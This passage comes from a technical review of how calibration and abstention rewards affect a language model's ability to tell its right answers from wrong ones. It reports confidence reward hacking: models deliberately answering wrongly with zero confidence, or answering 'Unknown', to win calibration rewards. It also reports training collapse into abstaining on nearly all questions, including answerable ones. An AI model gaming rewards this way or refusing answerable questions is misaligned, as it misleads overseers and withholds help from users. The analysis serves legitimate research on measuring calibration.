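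He also calculated how much each model's accuracy would rise if it answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about. Llama-3-8B-Base would go from 47.8% to 74.0%, and Gemma from 62.7% to 80.1%. The rank correlation between the information measure and this gain was 0.80 in the earlier version of the paper and is 1.00 in the current version, after corrections to the grading.

Neither figure is strong evidence, because there are only four models. A correlation of 0.80 means that the two rankings differ by one swap of adjacent models, and a random order would correlate at least that strongly one time in six. Both quantities also come from the same grades and confidence scores. The gain also depends on accuracy, since a model that is already right more often has less room to improve. Llama-3-8B-Instruct achieves 59% of the gain that a perfect ranking would give, and the base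 model achieves 55%, which reverses their order.

Before the correction, the automatic grader missed 53% of one model's right answers but only 26% of another's, mainly because the models differ in wordiness. Correcting this raised Mistral-7B's measured accuracy by 13.3 points and moved it from first to third place on the information measure. The earlier paper's finding that less accurate models have more informative confidence no longer held. If calibration training makes a model wordier, the same kind of grader could produce false changes in both accuracy and discrimination.

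### Rating the same fixed answers

A more direct approach is to give both models the same graded answers and ask how likely each answer is to be right. Because both models judge the same right and wrong answers, a difference in accuracy can't affect the comparison. Cacioli did something close to this in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* by measuring the probability that a model assigned to fixed right and wrong answers. Using fixed answers removed the effect of temperature on what the model wrote.

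In the Model C example, the original model and the version that learned 20 answers could both rate their confidence in the original's 100 answers. If the newer version still gives low confidence to the old wrong answers, both models have an AUROC of 0.75, and the apparent loss of discrimination disappears.

But the choice of answers can favor one model. Suppose training had instead taught C the answers to the 12 questions it got confidently wrong. It would then give low confidence to the original's wrong answers to those questions, so its AUROC on the original's answers would be 0.90. That score would reflect better knowledge of the subject and wouldn't show that C can spot the errors it still makes.

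The same thing can happen with the trained model's answers. If the original C gives low confidence to the 20 right answers that it never learned, its AUROC on that set is 0.50, while the trained version's is 0.60. A model may also have an advantage when it rates its own answers. Steyvers and Peters cite evidence that language models predict their own behavior better than they predict another model's. A trained model could therefore judge its own answers well but the original's poorly.

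It makes sense to run the comparison on both models' answers. If the trained model ranks both sets better than the original model does, an advantage in judging its own answers can't explain the result, although better knowledge still could. Both models should also see the full response, including any reasoning, because a model that has just worked through a problem has more information than one that sees only the final answer.

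### Keeping only the questions whose correctness didn't change

The other remedy removes the effect of new knowledge by leaving out every question that only one of the two models got right. Each model still rates its own answers, but on each remaining question either both models are right or both are wrong.

This works for both versions of C. When C learns 20 answers, its AUROC on the other 80 questions is 0.60 both before and after training. When it loses 20 answers, its AUROC on the other 80 is 0.75 both times. The comparison correctly shows no change in either case. The "before" figure has to come from the same 80 questions. C's AUROC on all 100 was 0.75 before training in both cases, so comparing that with the 0.60 in the first case would wrongly show a drop.

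However, the excluded questions are not a random sample. They are often at the edge of what the model knows, where it might be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Good self-monitoring is also hardest on these questions, and perhaps most useful. If training helped only there, the comparison would show no benefit. Some answers would change between right and wrong even without training, because the model samples its words at random, so researchers should run the original model twice to find out how many.

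A question can also remain in the set when the model gives two different wrong answers. The first may be a plausible mistake and the second an obvious blunder, which would raise AUROC, as it did for the damaged version of C. Requiring the two answers to be identical prevents this, but the remaining questions are then likely to be ones the model answers with high confidence. The excluded questions form a contrast set like those of Wang and colleagues, so researchers can test them separately.

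## Do rewards for stated confidence improve discrimination?

RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, is the confidence reward that Damani and colleagues use, and later work often builds on it. The model reasons about a question, writes an answer and then writes a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is

correctness − (*q* − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 or 0, as in the Brier score. At 0.9 confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. At 0.5, they earn 0.75 and −0.25.

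### What the reward favors

If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, its expected reward is

*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The second term is zero only if the model states the answer's actual chance of being right. The remaining *p*² increases with *p*, so the model also earns more by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both results and show that they also hold for other scoring rules if the penalty is bounded and a right answer earns enough.

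Over a whole test, the average reward is the model's accuracy *a* minus its Brier score. Replacing the Brier score with Murphy's three terms gives

average reward = *a*² + resolution − reliability.

Better discrimination therefore does raise the reward. But a model with no discrimination earns *a*² just by stating its average accuracy every time.

| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Average reward |
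|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1096 | 0.0171 | 0.268 |
| Always states 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.360 |
| B | 0.0001 | 0.0171 | 0.377 |
| C | 0 | 0.0600 | 0.420 |
| Perfect separation | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.600 |

The constant model collects 61% of the gain from A to C, and B collects 72%, though neither discriminates better than A.

RLCR uses GRPO, which samples a group of responses to the same question (32 here) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Confidences near 0.3 score best on average for a question the model gets right three times in ten, and confidences near 0.9 score best for one it gets right nine times in ten. If the model can't tell these questions apart, it would probably end up stating a constant confidence near its overall accuracy. For discrimination to improve, something in the question or the model's reasoning has to distinguish the two cases.

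### RLCR on HotpotQA

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer requires facts from two different paragraphs. Every question came with eight paragraphs. They removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They tested the model on 1,000 other questions with both necessary paragraphs present, so it couldn't raise its AUROC by noticing that evidence was missing. For comparison, they trained a second model with RLVR, which rewards only correctness.

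| Confidence score | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| RLVR model, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| RLVR model, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| RLVR model, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| RLCR model, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The RLCR model's stated confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.50, which is chance, for the RLVR model. The two models are almost equally accurate, so a change in accuracy can't explain much of the improvement.

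The fall in the Brier score makes the improvement look larger than it is. If the RLVR model had stated 0.63 on every question, its Brier score would have been 0.63 × 0.37, or about 0.233. That is 0.14 of the 0.16 fall from 0.37 to 0.21, and it requires no discrimination at all. For the RLCR model, the uncertainty term is 0.235, so resolution exceeds reliability by about 0.025. If the reliability term is close to zero, as the low ECE suggests, resolution is about a tenth of its maximum. It is a quarter for Model C. (The published scores have only two decimals, so the 0.025 could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.03.)

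The RLVR model's figures match those of a model that states 100% confidence on every question. Such a model would have a Brier score and an ECE equal to its error rate, 0.37, and an AUROC of 0.50 because its right and wrong answers would all have the same confidence. The RLVR model's AUROC is therefore weak evidence of how well its stated confidence could separate right answers from wrong ones if it were less saturated.

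The third row of the table is more informative. It uses the average probability that the RLVR model assigned to the tokens of its answer, which ranks answers at least as well as RLCR's stated confidence does. With 1,000 questions, the difference between 0.72 and 0.69 could easily be chance. Damani and colleagues explain that these probabilities are too high because the model has usually settled on an answer while reasoning, but a remapping could largely correct this problem of scale. The remapped probability would be the hardest baseline for RLCR to beat on HotpotQA, but the main results use the raw probability. Here RLCR looks more like Model E, which starts to report a distinction it already had, than like a model with new information about its errors.

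#### Different ways of asking

The two models also state their confidence under different conditions. The RLCR model first writes an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer, then gives a number, in a format it practiced throughout training. To get a number from the RLVR model, Damani and colleagues added a sentence to the end of its finished response, declaring thinking time over and leaving the model to fill in its confidence from 0 to 100.

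They tested how much this matters by swapping the conditions. With RLCR's prompt and a written analysis, the RLVR model's Brier score improved only from 0.37 to 0.35. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's score worsened from 0.21 to 0.23 and its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. The prompt therefore explains little of the calibration gain. They report no AUROCs for this comparison, but the Brier scores give some evidence about discrimination. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's 0.23 is barely better than the 0.236 it would get by always stating a confidence equal to its accuracy. Since the model is also somewhat miscalibrated, its confidence must still discriminate a little to score that well.

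### Math and unfamiliar datasets

Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15,000 math problems that have numerical answers. They averaged results over three math test sets, and also tested both sets of models on datasets unlike their training data. These are the AUROCs:

| Confidence score | Math, after math training | Other datasets, after math training | Other datasets, after HotpotQA training |
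|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, stated | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, answer probability | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| RLVR, separate classifier | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| RLCR with warm-up, stated | 0.78 | 0.66 | not tested |

On math, answer probability was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, so the explanation that fits HotpotQA doesn't apply. RLCR's confidence separated them much better, and the two models had nearly the same accuracy (72.9% for RLVR and 72.7% for RLCR).

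Still, the separate classifier did better than plain RLCR. Damani and colleagues trained this classifier, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, to read a question and the RLVR model's full solution and predict whether the solution was right. Its score of 0.78 shows that the written solutions contained much more information about their correctness than RLCR's stated confidence did.

The last row shows how some of that information can reach the stated confidence. Before reinforcement learning, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 500 of its own solutions, each followed by a step-by-step check written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, with no confidence numbers. AUROC on math rose from 0.67 to 0.78, although the confidence reward was the same and accuracy barely changed. Without this warm-up, the model's analyses of its math answers were mostly generic and seldom referred to particular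 steps. So on math, discrimination seems to have depended at least as much on how well the model checked its work as on the reward. The warm-up also lowered accuracy on the other datasets from 50.9% to 43.8%, which makes the 0.66 there hard to compare with the 0.60.

On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR did better than the classifier after both kinds of training. This is the strongest sign in these experiments that rewarding confidence during training does something a separate classifier doesn't. Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons: the model writes out an analysis, it has to keep adjusting its confidence as it improves, and it uses the same network to answer and to judge. But the two methods judged different sets of answers, so part of the difference may come from differences in the errors those sets contained.

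#### Averages hide the accuracy of each dataset

The Brier arithmetic used for HotpotQA doesn't work on these averages. After HotpotQA training, the RLCR model averaged 56.2% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.21 on the six other datasets. The uncertainty term at 56.2% accuracy is 0.246, but the difference of 0.036 can't simply be credited to discrimination.

But suppose a model gets 10% of one dataset right and 90% of another. Its average accuracy is 50%, for which the uncertainty term is 0.25. If it states 0.10 on every question in the first dataset and 0.90 on every question in the second, its Brier score is 0.09 in each, even though it can't separate right from wrong answers in either. Any error from using the average accuracy overstates discrimination, because the average of the datasets' uncertainty terms can't exceed the term for their average accuracy. Only the scores for each dataset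 can be split into Murphy's terms. AUROCs averaged over datasets avoid this particular problem.

#### Choosing among answers to one question

Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to each question from the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA and kept the one with the highest stated confidence. Averaged over seven datasets, accuracy rose as they sampled more responses. If confidence depended only on the question, this would be the same as choosing a response at random, and accuracy would stay flat. The model's confidence therefore carries some information about which of its answers to a question is right, although this test alone can't show that RLCR training is the cause.

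### Confidence reward hacking

RLCR includes a separate point for correctness because a model rewarded only for calibration can score higher by giving deliberately wrong answers. Under the squared error alone, an answer with a 30% chance of being right scores −0.21 on average, even if the model accurately states its confidence as 0.30, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and works out which rewards allow it.

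The test is to compare the best honest expected reward with the 0 that a deliberate error earns.

| Reward | Best honest reward at chance *p* | A deliberate error earns more when |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR | *p*² | never |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 2*p*² − *p* | *p* is below 50% |
| Correctness plus log score | *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) | *p* is below about 65% |
| Squared error alone | −*p*(1 − *p*) | *p* is anything below 100% |

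The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. It has no lower limit, so a fixed reward for correctness can't always outweigh the penalty. Tan and colleagues prove that a reward maximized by calibrated confidence is safe if a right answer never earns less than a wrong one as confidence approaches zero.

They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with thirteen different rewards. With the squared error or the log score alone, accuracy fell to 0.03% or lower on every dataset. With the doubled squared error, the model hacked the reward selectively. On a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, like the one used for RLCR, its relative loss of accuracy compared with the model trained only for correctness was 16% with both relevant paragraphs present, 45% with one missing, and 54% with both missing. The losses were largest where an honest attempt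 was least likely to succeed, as the calculation predicts. Late in training, some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

The calculation doesn't fully predict how the reward affects accuracy. The same reward drove accuracy to almost zero on DeepMath, a set of difficult math problems, but left it nearly unchanged on BigMath, even for the hardest third of the problems. Tan and colleagues don't establish exactly when a model discovers the exploit.

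Calibration measures can fail badly when accuracy changes. On BigMath, the hacked models, which were trained with the squared error or the log score alone, had a Brier score of 0.0002 or lower and an ECE of 0.005. Both are almost perfect, because the models were almost always wrong and reported near-zero confidence. AUROC also becomes unreliable with only a handful of right answers, and Tan and colleagues omit it when accuracy is below 0.1%.

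Milder hacking could raise AUROC the way the damage to Model C did, by adding errors that are easy to spot. Of the BigMath models, the one trained with correctness plus the log score had the highest AUROC, 0.860, compared with 0.820 for the one trained with the RLCR reward. It was also less accurate, at 63.4% compared with 66.8%, and those extra errors may explain some of its higher AUROC.

### Comparing rewards at equal accuracy

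The rewards that can't be hacked allow a cleaner comparison. In these experiments every model, including the one trained only for correctness, used the same prompt and wrote an analysis followed by a confidence from 0 to 100. This removes the difference in format that complicates the RLCR results. Each model answered every test question 16 times. On BigMath, four of the rewards gave these results:

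| Reward | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 67.4% | 0.528 | 0.317 | 0.317 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 67.0% | 0.668 | 0.234 | 0.183 |
| RLCR | 66.8% | 0.820 | 0.153 | 0.024 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 66.8% | 0.852 | 0.143 | 0.047 |

An honest report is also optimal under the second and fourth rewards, but they penalize errors in confidence differently. Overconfidence-1000 penalizes overstating confidence less than understating it, and the hybrid does the opposite.

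Accuracy barely changes here, but AUROC rises by 0.29 with the RLCR reward. The Brier score falls by 0.165, and stating a constant confidence of 0.674 for every answer would achieve 0.098 of that drop, or 59%. On HotpotQA, a constant confidence accounted for about 85% of the drop. These results don't fit the idea that a confidence reward only makes a model hedge more.

#### Easy, medium and hard problems

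BigMath mixes very easy and very hard problems, which inflates AUROC, so Tan and colleagues also split the test set into thirds by how often another model, Llama 3.1 8B, solved each problem.

| Third of the problems | Accuracy with RLCR reward | AUROC, correctness only | AUROC, RLCR reward | Brier score, RLCR reward | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.3% | 0.518 | 0.676 | 0.052 | 0.045 |
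| Medium | 74.8% | 0.523 | 0.724 | 0.166 | 0.188 |
| Hard | 31.2% | 0.523 | 0.708 | 0.236 | 0.215 |

(The last column is for a confidence that always equals the RLCR-trained model's accuracy on that third.)

Within each third, AUROC is about 0.70, compared with 0.82 overall, so a good part of the overall figure comes from distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. The improvement over the correctness-only model is still 0.16 to 0.20. Some of that improvement may also reflect differences in difficulty, since the middle third includes problems that Llama solved anywhere from 19% to 77% of the time.

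The Brier scores within the thirds look much worse. On both the easy and the hard problems, the RLCR-trained model scored worse than a constant confidence would have. Its average confidence was 9 points too low on the easy problems and 19 points too high on the hard ones. These errors largely offset each other across the whole test set, where its ECE was only 0.024. We would expect this pattern if the model's confidence only partly tracked difficulty.

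On the easy problems, the RLCR confidence reward also made calibration worse. The model hedged more than it should have, and its Brier score was 0.052, compared with 0.045 after correctness-only training. Its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.676 compared with 0.518.

#### A reward that mostly produced hedging

On DeepMath, training with Overconfidence-1000 produced nearly the constant model, which always states its own accuracy as its confidence. Accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 42.4% after correctness-only training. ECE was much lower (0.082 instead of 0.569), and so was the Brier score (0.247 instead of 0.568). But AUROC was only 0.545, compared with 0.503, and the constant model would have had a slightly better Brier score, 0.244.

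With the RLCR reward, the model reached an AUROC of 0.656 and a Brier score of 0.224 on DeepMath. By AUROC, its confidence did distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but giving every answer the same confidence would have achieved 94% of the Brier improvement over correctness-only training.

Overconfidence-1000 may have done so little for discrimination because it penalizes small errors in confidence only weakly. By Tan and colleagues' formulas, its penalty for a small error is about a fifth of the RLCR reward's when the answer has a 0.4 chance of being correct, and about an eighth when the chance is 0.7. Once the model's confidence is roughly right on average, it gains little reward by distinguishing answers with a 30% chance of being correct from those with a 50% chance. Both rewards have the same optimum, but the incentive may have been too weak for the model to reach it in 500 training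 steps.

Harsher penalties for overconfidence did not help consistently. Across the seven rewards of this kind, AUROC on BigMath rose steadily from 0.668 to 0.852 as the penalty shifted from underconfidence toward overconfidence. On DeepMath, all but Overconfidence-1000 gave AUROCs between 0.630 and 0.675, in no clear order, and accuracy fell to 26.4% with the hybrid reward. Each figure also appears to come from a single training run. Tan and colleagues report that frequent formatting failures affected both accuracy and calibration for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, which makes those results even harder to interpret.

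In both datasets, the correctness-only model stated nearly full confidence almost every time, so its AUROC was bound to be close to 0.5. Tan and colleagues found that confidence rewards can make stated confidence much more informative. They measured only stated confidence, so their results don't show how well the correctness-only model's answer probabilities would have ranked the same answers.

### A reward averaged over thresholds

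Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, arrive at the same reward as RLCR by a different route. They imagine users with different thresholds, each of whom withholds an answer if the stated confidence *q* is below their threshold *t*. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer −1 and a withheld answer 2*t* − 1. If all thresholds from 0 to 1 are equally common, the average is

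2*q* × correctness − *q*²,

which is RLCR's reward with the square multiplied out. The derivation explains what the confidence reward has to do with abstention: it is an abstention reward averaged over every threshold a user might choose. (Stating the threshold in the prompt and training the model to abstain accordingly worked poorly.)

They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on math problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard ones.

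| Confidence score | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | SNR gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, stated | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.599 | 0.084 |
| Correctness-only training, stated | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.518 | 0.101 |
| RLCR's reward, stated | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.161 | 0.802 |
| Cross-entropy reward, stated | 36.4% | 0.854 | 0.179 | 1.097 |
| Correctness-only training, critic | 38.7% | 0.881 | 0.141 | 1.202 |

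(The cross-entropy reward gives more weight to users with very low or very high thresholds.)

Unlike in the other two studies, the correctness-only model's stated confidence was already informative, with an AUROC of 0.786. The RLCR reward raised it to 0.902. This difference of 0.116 is only about two standard errors if each of the 100 problems counts once, but AUROC also rose on two other sets of competition problems, from 0.877 to 0.955 and from 0.886 to 0.951. These gains are better evidence of improved discrimination than a rise from 0.50, because ties in stated confidence alone can't explain such high starting values. Stating the same confidence for every answer would still produce about 80% of the fall in the Brier score.

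#### Why SNR gain rewards hedging

The last column shows the gain in signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the measure that Wu and colleagues emphasize most. SNR is the number of right answers the model gives divided by the number of wrong ones. They add up both numbers over all thresholds from 0 to 1, take the ratio of the totals, and divide it by the SNR when the model answers everything. SNR gain is the logarithm of the result.

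An answer with confidence 0.7 gets past every threshold up to 0.7, so it counts for 0.7 of an answer in the sum. The whole measure therefore simplifies to

SNR gain = ln(average confidence in right answers / average confidence in wrong answers).

Model A's averages are 0.93 and 0.905, which give an SNR gain of 0.03. Model B ranks its answers exactly as A does, but its SNR gain is 0.12, more than four times as high. Model C's SNR gain is 0.44. If A subtracted 0.8 from every confidence, its averages would be 0.13 and 0.105 and its SNR gain would be 0.21, higher than B's. A model can therefore raise its SNR gain by hedging more, even if its discrimination doesn't improve and it becomes badly underconfident.

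This affects the paper's main comparison with larger models. Wu and colleagues report an SNR gain of 0.806 for one version of their small model and 0.207 for GPT-5. The AUROCs are the better figures for comparing how well each model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and they also favor the small model, 0.883 to 0.706. In the table, the cross-entropy reward produced a higher SNR gain than RLCR's reward but a lower AUROC.

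#### What the critic already predicted

PPO, the training algorithm that Wu and colleagues mainly used, trains a second network, called the critic, alongside the model to predict the reward a response will receive. When the reward is for correctness only, the critic's prediction at the end of the response estimates the chance that the answer is right.

The critic's AUROC of 0.881 is close to the 0.902 of the model trained to state its confidence, and the difference means little with only 100 problems. The critic's Brier score was better. So training with an ordinary correctness reward, without one for confidence, also produced a predictor that ranked answers about as well. As with the classifier in the RLCR experiments, a network trained on graded answers achieved much of the discrimination.

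Wu and colleagues also looked at how the critic's estimate changed during a solution. It fell when the model reached a contradiction or started guessing, and rose when the model verified a result. It didn't fall at the earlier step where the mistake occurred. This suggests that the critic mostly detects visible signs of trouble and can't locate the mistake.

#### From math to factual questions

Wu and colleagues tested transfer by giving the math-trained models SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The model trained with RLCR's reward answered 5.8% correctly and had an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 6.2% and 0.561 for the starting model. Its discrimination improved substantially on a subject it hadn't trained on, while its accuracy stayed about the same, so the improvement didn't come from greater knowledge. Some of it may come from recognizing which questions are obscure.

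Its calibration transferred much less well. The Brier score improved from 0.762 to 0.341, but a constant confidence of 0.058 would have scored 0.055. Wu and colleagues conclude that the critic generalized worse than stated confidence, and the critic's Brier score of 0.525 supports that. But the critic's problem was mainly the scale of its estimates, since its AUROC was 0.734, slightly higher than that of stated confidence. The two AUROCs come from different sets of answers, and only 3.1% of the answers the critic judged were right.

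Like Damani and colleagues, they also used confidence to choose among several answers to the same question. They point out that a calibrated model can still fail at this, because it can state the same confidence in a right and a wrong answer to one question. But choosing by the trained model's confidence gave better answers than choosing by the correctness-only model's stated confidence. Training therefore seems to have added some information about individual answers to the stated confidence, beyond the difficulty of the question.

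In a further experiment, the model stated its confidence in each step of a solution, while the reward still depended only on whether the final answer was right. When the lowest step confidence served as the confidence in the whole answer, the AUROC for individual steps rose from 0.617 before training to 0.788, with GPT-5 judging which steps were correct. To earn the reward, the model had to find the weakest step, which it couldn't do just by lowering its confidence in general.

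### Rewarding the ranking directly

All these rewards increase when a model only corrects its average confidence. A reward based on the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) would not increase, so Models A and B would earn the same reward. Luo and colleagues proposed a reward of this kind in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) to better separate truth from hallucination, and Tan and colleagues cite it.

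Such a reward has the opposite weakness, since it gives the model no particular incentive to be calibrated, as Tan and colleagues note. A model could give every right answer a confidence of 0.02 and every wrong one 0.01 and still get the best possible AURC for its accuracy. Remapping the confidences afterward could fix the calibration.

Because AURC also improves with accuracy, a model could earn this reward too without getting any better at recognizing its errors.

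## Do rewards for abstaining improve discrimination or only set the threshold?

Under an abstention reward, the model doesn't have to state a probability. It answers or declines, and in the usual form a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. If an answer has a chance *q* of being right, giving it earns on average

*q* − λ(1 − *q*) = (1 + λ)*q* − λ.

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ and abstaining scores 0, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being correct, *q*, is above λ/(1 + λ). A penalty λ of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. Some studies keep the penalty at 1 and vary the reward for abstaining, *r*. The threshold is then (1 + *r*)/2, so a reward of −0.5 gives 0.25 and a reward of 0.5 gives 0.75.

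Changing λ alone only moves the model along its risk–coverage curve. But the model still has to estimate which side of the threshold each answer is on, and it gets more reward when those estimates are accurate.

### When better discrimination earns more

These are the total rewards for the running example of 100 questions:

| Model | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Reward at λ = 1 | Reward at λ = 3 |
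|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 20 | −60 |
| B | 48 | 22 | 26 | −18 |
| C | 48 | 12 | 36 | 12 |
| D | 42 | 28 | 14 | −42 |
| Abstains on everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 1, B gains 6 of the 16 points that separate A from C, although it discriminates no better than A. With a penalty of 3, even D, which abstains at random, scores higher than A. At that penalty, a model with only A's information does best by abstaining on everything, because even its better group of answers is right 69% of the time, below the 75% threshold. Total abstention can therefore be the best response to a strict penalty, rather than a failure of training, when a model can't pick out a sufficiently accurate group of answers.

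An abstention reward also gives a narrower incentive than a confidence reward, because it rewards better discrimination only when that moves answers to the correct side of one threshold. A confidence reward in effect averages over all thresholds. For example, model E could split A's better group into 46 answers that are 78% right and 24 that are 50% right. At λ = 1, this split doesn't raise the score, because E scores 26 whether or not it gives the 24 answers. At λ = 3, E can give only the 46 and score 6, while A can score at most 0 with the information it has.

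Most of these studies train with GRPO. Suppose the model gives eight responses to a question, of which two are right, four are wrong and two are abstentions. At λ = 1 the average reward is −0.25, so abstaining scores above average and becomes more likely. At λ = 0.2 the average is 0.15, and abstaining becomes less likely. Over thousands of questions, this feedback could teach the model new signs that it is about to make an error, or just teach it to act on signs it already recognized.

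### TruthRL's three-valued reward

Wei and colleagues used a penalty of 1, which implies a threshold of 0.5. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and supplied retrieved documents with each question. They also trained a version with a correctness-only reward and two with a different reward for abstaining.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy of answers given |
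|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| Correctness only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| Abstaining earns −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 68% |
| Abstaining earns 0 (TruthRL) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |
| Abstaining earns 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 76% |

The correctness-only model answers almost everything, so it can roughly stand in for TruthRL forced to answer every question. TruthRL gives 20.1 points fewer wrong answers and 3.7 points fewer right ones than the correctness-only model. If both models would have given the same answers when forced, only about 16% of the answers TruthRL withheld were right, compared with 60% of all answers, so its abstentions are far better than random.

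The last three rows look like one model at three thresholds. Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5, and about 13% of the additional withheld answers would have been right. Raising it again to 0.5 raises the threshold to 0.75, and about 63% of the additional ones would have been right. In the second step, the model gave up more right answers than wrong ones. That is what a stricter threshold should do, since it requires withholding answers that are more likely right than wrong. (These are separately trained models, so some of their answers will differ for other reasons.)

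Wei and colleagues have other evidence that TruthRL abstains selectively. It abstained on 84.5% of a subset of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, but on only 24% of the full test. It got the other 15.5% of the hard questions wrong, while the correctness-only model got nearly all of the hard questions wrong. The result on the hard questions alone wouldn't show selectivity, because a model that always abstained would do even better on them.

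They also found that, during training, the share of abstentions rose in response groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, but fell in groups that also contained a right answer. So the model was learning to treat the two kinds of questions differently, although the questions in each category also changed as it learned.

These results don't establish that training improved discrimination, because the TruthRL paper doesn't report how well the starting model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Taking the most common of several sampled responses from the starting model produced fewer wrong answers and more right answers and abstentions as the number of samples grew. This suggests that the starting model already contained useful information, and the paper interprets it as a sign of strong potential. One could compare the TruthRL model with the starting model abstaining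 on the 24% of questions where its sampled answers disagree most. That would help show whether training improved discrimination or only taught the model to use information it already had. The correctness-only model should have the same test, because it answers more questions correctly than the starting model.

### How models end up abstaining on everything

*KARL* uses the same three-valued reward as a baseline and finds that training with it can collapse. Early on, many response groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining scores above average in these groups, so the model abstains more. With a batch size of 64, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct quickly reached 100% abstention on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Every response in a group then earned the same reward, so GRPO had nothing to compare and learning stopped.

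Abstaining is a sensible response to the questions in those groups, but it does harm when it spreads to questions the model could have answered. It spreads more easily if the model can't yet tell the two kinds apart. The main runs did not collapse completely, but the Llama model abstained on 53.6% of questions and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 83.0%.

*KARL* proposes a reward that depends on the group of sampled responses. Abstaining earns 1 if none of them is right and −1 if any is, while a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. This also lowers the threshold for abstaining, which is 0.5 with the fixed reward. If the seven other responses in a group all attempt an answer, abstaining earns more on average than answering only when (1 − *q*)<sup>7</sup> exceeds *q*, the chance that an answer is right. This happens when *q* is below about 0.20. For half of the questions in the first stage of training,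 the model also gets a correctness-only reward, under which abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer.

We would therefore expect KARL to answer more questions even if it discriminates no better. We can again use the model trained only for correctness in place of a forced-answer pass. *H* is the share of wrong answers withheld, and *F* is the share of right answers withheld.

| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained | *H* | *F* | d′ |
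|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fixed reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 0.62 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Qwen, fixed reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.85 |

By this estimate, KARL withholds a much smaller share of both right and wrong answers, while d′ rises slightly for Llama and falls slightly for Qwen. The paper's own reliability score, which combines the shares of right, wrong and withheld answers, improves with KARL from 59.8 to 66.8 for Llama and from 26.0 to 51.3 for Qwen. Most of that gain could come from a better-placed threshold.

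The estimate is rough because the correctness-only model may correctly answer some questions that the other two would get wrong if forced to answer, and because a single-point d′ depends on the shape of the confidence distributions. When *KARL* varies the share of correctness-only questions in the first stage between 0 and 75%, d′ calculated the same way ranges from 0.67 to 1.00, so differences of 0.1 mean little. Making each model answer every question would give a much more reliable estimate, but the main results include only the shares of right, wrong and withheld answers.

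The grader can also cause a collapse. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers during training with a rule-based check, 3.6% of responses were wrong and essentially none were right, so the model must have abstained on about 96%. Such a check probably marks many correct answers wrong because of their wording. If it rejects half of them, an answer with a 90% chance of being right earns the reward only 45% of the time, and at λ = 1 the model should withhold it. The resulting abstention looks like extreme caution but is a correct response to the grader's errors.

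The opposite failure occurs when a model never samples an abstention during training, because GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model samples. When KARL's first stage rewarded only correctness on every question, the model stopped abstaining and didn't start again in the second stage, even though that stage rewarded abstention. A low abstention rate after training therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model was confident enough to answer.

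#### Adjusting the reward to the question

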